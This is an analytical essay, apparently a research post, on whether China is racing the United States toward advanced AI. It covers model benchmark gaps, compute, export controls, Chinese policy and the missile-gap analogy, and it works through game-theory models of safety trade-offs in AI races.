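The choice of benchmarks explains most of the spread. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used problems that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96. Companies can train their models for public tests, and a test that every good model nearly aces can't show how far ahead the best one is. Although DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested a smaller gap, the company acknowledged being three to six months behind when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

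Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model caused the most excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

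*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published for Kimi K3, which it had announced the day before. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. On a separate set of hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Government testers in Britain and the United States also found it well behind the newest American models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

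The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and K3 is very good at both. The index is therefore a reasonable guide for a company choosing a model for everyday work, but a poor one for anyone worried about superintelligence.

### Why one pair of models can give two gaps

The gap also depends on whether the analyst looks backwards or forwards. Suppose the best American model scores 100 and American scores rise by two points a month, while the best Chinese model scores 90 and Chinese scores rise by one point a month. Looking backwards, China is five months behind, because American models passed 90 five months ago, but looking forwards, it will need ten months to reach 100. scaling01's central estimates were that Moonshot and Zhipu would take between eight and nine months to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced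 in April. These forecasts are less certain than the backward-looking figures.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent for the gap between the two countries' best models. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called this the lowest on record, so the two figures presumably measure different things. Neither figure shows how much better the leading model is on hard tasks. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

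Nearly all of these estimates compare released models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, so counting from first internal use would make the gap that much longer. Chinese companies may delay releasing their models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs more thoroughly for safety, which could add another month to the gap.

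The House committees concluded in November that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. Their evidence is a September report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. That is a lag of about five months, hardly different from six. Their other argument is stronger, because a rival can do harm even when it is months behind. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

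### How much of the progress is China's own

The committees also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distil American models, which makes it hard to tell what the gap measures. Since around the autumn of 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation may be part of the reason, but scaling01 points out that following is also easier than leading, and that companies can train for the kinds of task in the index.

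The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because public American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. If so, American companies have some control over the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

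### Chips, data centres and money

The United States is much further ahead in resources than in models. The newsletter debatearguments (2026) gives two counts of data centres, 4,540 American against 369 Chinese and 5,427 against 449, both about twelve to one. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that American cloud companies will invest roughly $1 trillion in 2027, about eight times as much as Chinese ones. Both measures are crude, since a small server room can count the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips, and cloud companies don't spend all their money on AI. But both suggest a large American lead, which is consistent with the tenfold advantage in compute that Astral Codex Ten assumed.

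China may have about a tenth of the compute, yet its models are only months behind, partly because a company can put most of its chips into one good model. The shortage matters more once the model is finished, because compute also limits how many copies a country can run and how fast. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run ten times as many copies to do research or hacking would have an advantage.

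In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the Chinese government was probably spending more on AI than American federal and state governments, but that private investment was far larger in the United States than in China. Stanford has since put American private investment at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global.

Chinese companies get some of their compute from the state. The House committees report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. This support is substantial, but it is spread across several competing companies. A national project to build superintelligence would more likely concentrate the scarce chips in one place, and Transformer found no concerted attempt to do that.

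### What Chinese policy asks for

The main policy is the AI+ initiative, which China's State Council set out in August 2025. It is meant to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a general-purpose technology to improve many sectors and were not aiming for AGI. He said the army and security agencies had long wanted AI too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China, the United States, and the AI Race* similarly contrasts an American bet on enormous computing clusters with a Chinese plan to spread AI through industry.

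The State Council also wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make customers dependent on Chinese technology. This is a plan to win a contest for customers, which is also how David Sacks sees the race.

The March 2026 five-year plan goes a little further, with a line about exploring paths to general AI. But "explore" is a weak verb in a plan that sets firm targets elsewhere, and the Chinese term for general AI can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. The Politburo had also already called for attention to general AI in April 2023. The line is evidence that officials take the possibility seriously, but not that they have decided to try to build it first.

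Public plans can mislead, as Khrushchev's boasts did. But thousands of local officials and state companies also act on China's plans, so false priorities would misdirect their work. The government could more easily leave something out. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If so, some officials have begun to treat those models as strategic assets and not only as exports. That would fit a growing interest in superintelligence, but also, equally well, a wish to protect trade secrets or charge more.

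### What the companies want

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Zhipu describes AGI as its aim, as does DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

Chinese AI companies have less money than their American rivals. Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would spend at least ¥380 billion, about $53 billion, on computing over three years. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But investors valued the company at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it can probably raise much more. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but that the bans on advanced chips were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* quotes only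 the part about money.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both these constraints and Beijing's priorities. A company short of chips has good reason to work on cheap, efficient models even if it would rather build something else. With more chips, it might therefore try to build superintelligence, even if government policy stayed the same. The companies' stated aims are evidence of what they would do with more compute, while the state's plans are better evidence of what the government will help them do.

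### Warnings and reassurances

Americans have made confident claims about Chinese AI for years, and some of them are now old enough to check.

| Date | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI: China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change | Not so far, but the decade ends in 2031 |
| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, formerly the US Air Force's chief software officer: China's victory was "already a done deal" | Wrong about models; every frontier model since 2023 has been American |
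| 2023 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI: China was spending three times as much on AI | Wrong about total spending; possibly right in direction about government money |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission: the United States was probably two or three years ahead | Too reassuring; the largest gap Epoch AI has measured is 14 months |

The commission's warning is the hardest to judge because the government acted on it. Transformer describes the commission's report as a lasting influence on policy and on the people who carried it out. Jason Matheny, for example, worked at the commission and then helped establish the export controls of October 2022. If those controls held China back, the warning may have helped prevent what it predicted.

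Chaillan made the clearest mistake when he told the Financial Times in 2021 that the United States would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. He may have meant military use of AI, where American bureaucracy frustrated him, but even that would not justify calling the contest already over.

Wang's claim that the Chinese government spends more on AI than the American government is defensible, but it is misleading as a warning because companies provide most of the money for AI in the United States.

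Reassuring estimates of the American lead were wrong too. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* says many people assumed the United States was more than a year ahead, and it now puts the gap at two to three months. Schmidt had changed his mind by December 2024, when he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in six months. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a month after o1's full release and four months after its preview. After this surprise, most experts put the gap at six to nine months at most, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

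These claims are well known because they were striking, so they can't show how often American experts are wrong. But they include errors in both directions within a few years, and Schmidt was associated with one of each. Estimates of Soviet missiles also went from far too high to far too low in a few years.

### A new missile gap?

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (October 2026) argued that people who think China would win if the United States slowed down are misreading China's capabilities.

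The comparison with the missile gap holds in some respects. In both cases, most of the alarm is about a forecast, and the United States had far more of what mattered than its rival did. Physical limits also make a sudden surge less likely. To build superintelligence quickly, China would need chips and data centres that it does not yet have, and outsiders would probably notice them, just as a Soviet force of 500 missiles would have left traces.

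The February 1960 estimate of Soviet missiles, however, was at least 35 times too high, whereas estimates of the AI gap differ by a few months, partly because they measure different things. CAISI can also settle many of the disputes by running the Chinese models on its own computers, while analysts in 1960 had no Soviet missiles to test.

Most people who oppose slowing down AI development accept that China is behind but fear that it would catch up if American companies stopped, much as believers in the missile gap thought the Soviet Union was about to take the lead. Evidence that China is behind today doesn't refute that fear. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying.

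Suppose China is seven months behind and American companies stop for a year. If China kept up the pace at which American models had been improving, it would catch up after seven months. If it managed only half that pace without new American models to learn from, it would need 14 months, and the United States would still be ahead at the end of the year. Vagle's conclusion would hold in the second case but not in the first. China's actual pace could fall between the two, since it could keep learning from existing American models for a while. Nobody has measured the two components well enough to say.

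The missile gap is the closest parallel to the debate over China's intentions. Americans who expect China to rush to superintelligence are relying on a judgment about what its leaders want, as the Air Force did with Soviet leaders in 1960. China's published plans give that judgment little support, and testing Chinese models cannot confirm it or rule it out.

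## Whether each country's AI effort is a response to the other's

Even if China is not racing to superintelligence, it may be doing more in AI than it would if the United States were doing less, and the United States may be responding to China in the same way. Officials in both countries often give the other country's efforts as their reason, but this is weak evidence on its own because citing a rival helps them get funding. Dates are more useful, since a programme that began in 2017 cannot have been a response to something that happened in 2022.

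### Where China's 2017 plan came from

Some people think that the State Council's 2017 plan, which first made Americans fear losing an AI race, was itself a reaction to American successes. The main events before it were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The US Secretary of Defense announces the "Third Offset", a strategy to keep America's military lead through new technology |
| 2015 | China's State Council launches "Internet+", a campaign to spread internet technology through industry |
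| March 2016 | AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go |
| May 2016 | China issues a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two papers on AI strategy |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats the Chinese champion Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |

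In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee says Ke Jie's 2017 match against AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment" and set off the government's rush into AI. But the State Council finished its AI plan on 8 July, six weeks after the match. The plan set targets up to 2030 and several ministries had to accept it, so work on it would have started before the match.

The 2016 AlphaGo match is a more plausible cause, though Chinese policy was already moving in this direction. According to CSET's translation of the May 2016 *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, officials wrote the plan to carry out the 2015 Internet+ campaign, which began before AlphaGo was famous.

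The White House papers probably had more influence on what the 2017 plan contained. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* reports that many Chinese strategists read them as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy, and that China "swiftly emulated" the approach. Outside analysts found similarities ranging from the main objectives to detailed recommendations. These similarities are better evidence of influence than the timing, because two governments excited by the same technology might well publish plans within a year of each other without copying. But a government can copy a rival's plan out of admiration rather than fear.

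The State Council gave both international and domestic reasons for pursuing AI. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the opening survey puts international competition first and warns, without naming the United States, that "major developed countries" are treating AI as a matter of national security. It then turns to slowing growth, an ageing population and environmental limits.

China's AI plan also had bureaucratic reasons behind it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster attribute the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence. The plan tied AI to nearly every other major science programme and called for a new office inside the ministry. Rogier Creemers compares the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with many wishes and little about how to achieve them. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) note in *From Riding a Wave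 to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

American successes probably made the plan more ambitious and may have brought it forward, but China would have had an AI policy without them. The plan can't have been a response to American talk of an AI race with China, because that talk mostly came afterwards. To the extent that Chinese officials were reacting, it was to technology and strategies that existed, which is ordinary action and reaction and doesn't require a false belief.

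### What Chinese military writers say about the United States

*The US Factor* also examines a much larger body of Chinese writing. The researchers searched China's biggest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They read all 140 they found, which were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities and companies.

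Ninety of the articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The researchers conclude that American success is a primary source of Chinese anxiety. But they counted only mentions, and an article about how armies use AI would mention the American army anyway. They did not count how many articles give the United States as a reason for China to act, so that number could be anything up to 90.

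Some Chinese writers did cite the American AI effort as a reason for China's. Wang Li, of the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang's employer would benefit if the government agreed. Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, argued that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time. Americans who fear a Chinese lead make similar arguments.

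The oldest article in the collection gives reason not to read too much into such appeals. In 1988 its author cited rapid American progress in software for military decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency", but Chinese military writers showed hardly any interest in the subject until 2015. Their interest grew after the Third Offset and AlphaGo, but AI was also starting to work much better in those years, which would have attracted them anyway.

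The researchers acknowledge that their search favoured enthusiasts. The articles are also public and do not state official policy, but they are good evidence that Chinese military thinkers measure themselves against the United States. The researchers warn that anxiety on both sides could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also find that the Chinese writers mostly wanted to narrow the gap, whereas American commentators feared losing the race.

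### Chips before and after the export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Fear that China would reach AGI first can explain only part of the decision, because ChatGPT came out a month later, and Transformer dates the administration's strongest worries about AGI to after its release. The controls also continued several years of economic pressure on China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) traces this pressure from President Trump's first-term tariffs, through a ban on federal purchases from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, to Biden's efforts to make American supply chains less dependent on China.

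China wanted to make its own chips before the controls were imposed. The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, five years before Washington restricted them. Creemers wrote at the time that China had been putting more emphasis on "indigenous innovation" and saw reliance on foreign technology as a security risk. Phenomenal World also dates an aggressive push for self-sufficiency to 2017.

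The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than they changed the government's aims. A company that can buy the best Nvidia chips has little reason to use worse Chinese ones, and the controls took away that choice. According to Phenomenal World, the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect". Both judgments are reasonable, but measuring the effect would require knowing how much chip spending Beijing and the companies had already planned before October 2022.

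### DeepSeek as a Sputnik moment

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", and Senator Chuck Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate. According to American Affairs, R1's technical advances were overstated. Sputnik sped up American weapons programmes, but people seem mostly to have used R1 as a new argument for what they already wanted.

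David Sacks, for example, said that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had promised to undo Biden's rules and rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been the cause. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips, whereas a race would suggest more demand for them.

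Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and the public in both countries talked about DeepSeek. The company had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that American export controls allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A House committee treated R1 as evidence that the controls were leaking and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said R1 had shattered the illusion that controls could hold China back. American officials therefore had a reason to tighten the controls, and Chinese officials had a reason to rely more on Chinese technology. If R1 had failed, both could have argued for the same policies, because American officials could have said the controls were working and Chinese officials could have said they were hurting China.

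Members of the public were often less excited. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

### The Action Plan and the chips China refused

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the race for global dominance as its reason for removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. Technology companies had asked for much of this. OpenAI's advice to the administration mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

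China published its main AI policy a month later, and it did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Chinese officials had presumably written most of it before they saw the American plan, so this is only modest evidence that they were not alarmed. China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, though Phenomenal World describes this as a variation on China's existing programme of building infrastructure abroad.

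That same summer the administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip to satisfy Biden's rules, but Trump's officials had blocked its sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump that America would gain if China depended on American chips. The decision and the later sales of the more powerful H200 are hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner of the race will permanently dominate the loser. Former officials from Trump's first term objected that the H20 sales endangered America's economic and military edge.

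Beijing did not welcome the offer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a poor choice of words given China's history with the opium trade. Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of any Nvidia chip.

The refusal looks like what Harold Brown complained of, that the Soviet Union kept building when the United States cut back. It fits the view that China wants its own chips whatever Washington does. But it could also be a lasting effect of the 2022 controls, since a customer who has lost a supplier once may not want to depend on that supplier again. Lutnick's remark makes it even harder to tell which explanation is right.

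### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a very mild measure, under which developers could choose to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release so that it could find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. The draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

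Trump called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026), Sacks warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Officials had thought Sacks supported the order.

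People close to the decision gave other explanations. One told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and a technology industry source questioned why the Treasury would have a leading role (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*). Some sources told Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives could not attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

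Trump signed a version on 2 June, twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. The review remained voluntary, but the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before the company shares it with other trusted partners. This period and the earlier one end at different points, so the cut may be smaller than it looks. China's position can hardly have changed much in twelve days, which suggests that the race was not the decisive objection and at most delayed the order and shortened the review.

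### How the race argument works against regulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind it: a lead gained by moving faster will last, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed helps national security more than the missing safeguards would have. Abiri rejects all three, and disputes the first, for example, by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

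Supporters of deregulation could answer that the United States can't risk a delay because its lead is small. They can therefore make their case whatever the gap is, which gives officials little reason to find out whether their estimate of the rival is right. Sacks cited a close race in January 2025 to defend repealing rules, and Trump cited an American lead in May 2026 to postpone new ones.

The May order is a useful test of the assumption about speed. Even if every company had taken part and waited the full 90 days, they would have delayed their releases but not their research. Chinese companies that learn from released American models would have had to wait too. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the delay would still have hurt the companies, but it would have shortened the American lead by much less than 90 days.

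Appeals to the race with China do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States needed the ban to keep from losing to China, but it did not become law.

Deregulation is "mutually assured" only if the same argument also works in China, and the evidence from China is mostly a few people's remarks. The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan was describing this problem. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Xiao argues that talk of a race puts speed before safety and makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without appearing to give something up.

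These people know the Chinese debate well, but they also want more cooperation on safety, which gives them a reason to blame whatever stands in its way. None of them names a Chinese safety rule that officials dropped or weakened because of American rhetoric. That rhetoric has not ruled out talks either. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Three days later the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

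### Spending that needs no foreign rival

Most of the American buildup is private. Phenomenal World puts the 2025 spending of four companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, at $320 billion, compared with an expected $98 billion for AI in all of China. Microsoft's finance chief told investors in July 2025 that demand for its AI services was still improving. Rivalry among these companies could explain most of this spending even without competition from China. Government policy may have helped them build faster, but nobody has shown how much of the spending depended on it.

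The link from belief to action is therefore strongest for the export controls, which were meant to slow China rather than to build anything in America. It is weaker for regulation, where officials had other motives, and weakest for investment, which is the largest part of the American effort.

There is also good evidence that China responds to the United States in some ways. Its military writers study American plans, and its companies have had to adapt to the chip controls. But the claim that these responses will turn into a race to superintelligence is only an inference, and some evidence counts against it. In 2025 Xi Jinping was trying to slow AI investment, because officials feared a glut of products and many new data centres were partly idle. A leader who thought the country's survival depended on winning such a race would be unlikely to discourage investment in AI.

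He could still change course. The Soviet Union did not have 500 ICBMs until about six years after Kennedy's first request for more missiles, and the United States imposed its chip controls only four years ago.

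## What could correct a mistaken belief about a rival's AI

Corona's satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because missile sites are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build. A camera can't detect an AI model's abilities. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Algorithms are even harder to observe, since an improvement that halves the cost of training may exist only in a few files and engineers' heads.

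### What outsiders can see

Some of what goes into a model is visible, and outsiders can test the models that companies release.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Roughly how much computing a company will have, often before the site opens | Whether the site will train a new model or serve customers |
| Power use | The most chips that could be running | How good the chips and algorithms are |
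| Chip sales | Legal purchases | Smuggled chips, home-made chips and computers rented abroad |
| Released models | The least that the developer can do | What the developer is keeping back |
| Hiring and publications | What a company is working on | Whether the work is succeeding |

Suppose a Chinese site draws 500 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. The site can then run at most about 333,000 chips. Analysts may still not know whether a tenth or eight tenths of them are training one new model, an eightfold range. If the company's algorithms might also get anywhere from half to twice the usual result out of each chip, the range becomes 32-fold, even though the analysts measured the power exactly. The February 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was wrong by about that much. A model trained with 32 times the effective computing would not be 32 times as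 capable, but it could be far ahead of anything on the market.

Chip sales are just as ambiguous. After the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips, and some Chinese companies have rented them in foreign data centres. Few orders could mean that Chinese chips are good, that they are bad but protected from competition, or that companies are getting their computing elsewhere.

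A halt in publishing can also be evidence of what a rival is doing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he guessed that they were working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not work out from the missing papers how far they had got.

Americans can run most leading Chinese models themselves, but Chinese analysts can only send questions to the best American models on the market and can't test those that companies keep for their own staff. Beijing can therefore overestimate the United States more easily than Washington can overestimate China. If China restricted foreign access to its best models, Washington would lose its best evidence and might take the restriction as a sign of a secret programme.

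### Whether better information calms a race

Governments that learn more about each other may not race less. In the case of the missile gap, the United States planned nearly 600 more missiles after it learned how few the Soviet Union had.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge of a rival can make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams,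 where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such bitter rivals, with µ at 2, have capabilities of 1.5 (team A) and 1.3 (team B). If both know this, B will give up all its precautions whenever that would let it win, so A can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set safety at half that capability. A then chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

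Now suppose B's capability is only 0.4. If A knows this, it can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls to zero. If A doesn't know, it still chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk stays at 25 percent. Knowing a rival's capability therefore lowers the risk when one team is far ahead and raises it when the race is close.

The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas for two teams.

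| | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters a lot, milder rivals (µ = 2, e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters little, milder rivals (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team that can see it is well behind would rather let a careful rival win than take risks to win itself. Total ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that test their own models every day can hardly avoid knowing their own capabilities.

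The model compares teams that have accurate information with teams that have none, and no team in it believes anything false. But its rules also show what threat inflation could do. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 0.4, but A believes that B has 1.3. A will cut its safety to 0.2 and run an 80 percent risk of disaster in a race it could have won with full precautions. Correcting A's mistake would remove the danger. If A instead thought a close rival was far behind, correcting that mistake would make A less careful.

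Whether a lead of seven months counts as close depends on how much time a company could save by neglecting safety. If dropping every precaution would save two months, the leader in this model can take every precaution and still win. If dropping them would save a year, a leader with a bitter rival can keep only seven twelfths of its precautions. Amodei's case for preserving an American lead rests on similar reasoning. But the model leaves out a good deal. It has one race and one winner, whereas real companies can come second and still make money, and governments can negotiate.

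A later model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), which Hatz summarises, combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. In the model, closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous. More surprisingly, safety work can increase the risk by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner. For example, suppose a government will deploy a system once the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent. The current version has a 15 percent chance, and a better one due in a year will have a 5 percent chance. If researchers reduce the current version's risk to 10 percent, the government will deploy it now and accept twice the risk it would have run by waiting.

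Judging by both models, governments should choose carefully what they tell each other. Proof of a rival's progress is calming if the rival is far behind, but may not be if it is close. Sharing information about precautions is more promising, since two teams that could see each other being careful would have less reason to skip precautions themselves, but it is also difficult. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety, which found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

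### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Specialists writing soon afterwards in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

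In Washington in September, the two leaders named their dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and added a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Berkowitz, the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general. The name is therefore not evidence that China has taken up the goal of building AI far beyond human ability.

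Before the third meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

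The agreement on military decisions is the hardest to check. A photograph of a drone doesn't show whether a person has to approve its attacks, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. The agreement's scope is also unclear, because in the same interview Bessent spoke both of human involvement in "any military decisions" and of a rule only for "major" operations, which would leave out most of what a drone does. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep a similar promise about launching nuclear weapons, and point out that the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate part of the launch decision.

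The incident channel is easier to check, since each government can at least find out whether anyone answers. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares it with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Those centres pass on notices of events both countries can define, such as missile launches, but nobody has publicly defined an AI incident. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

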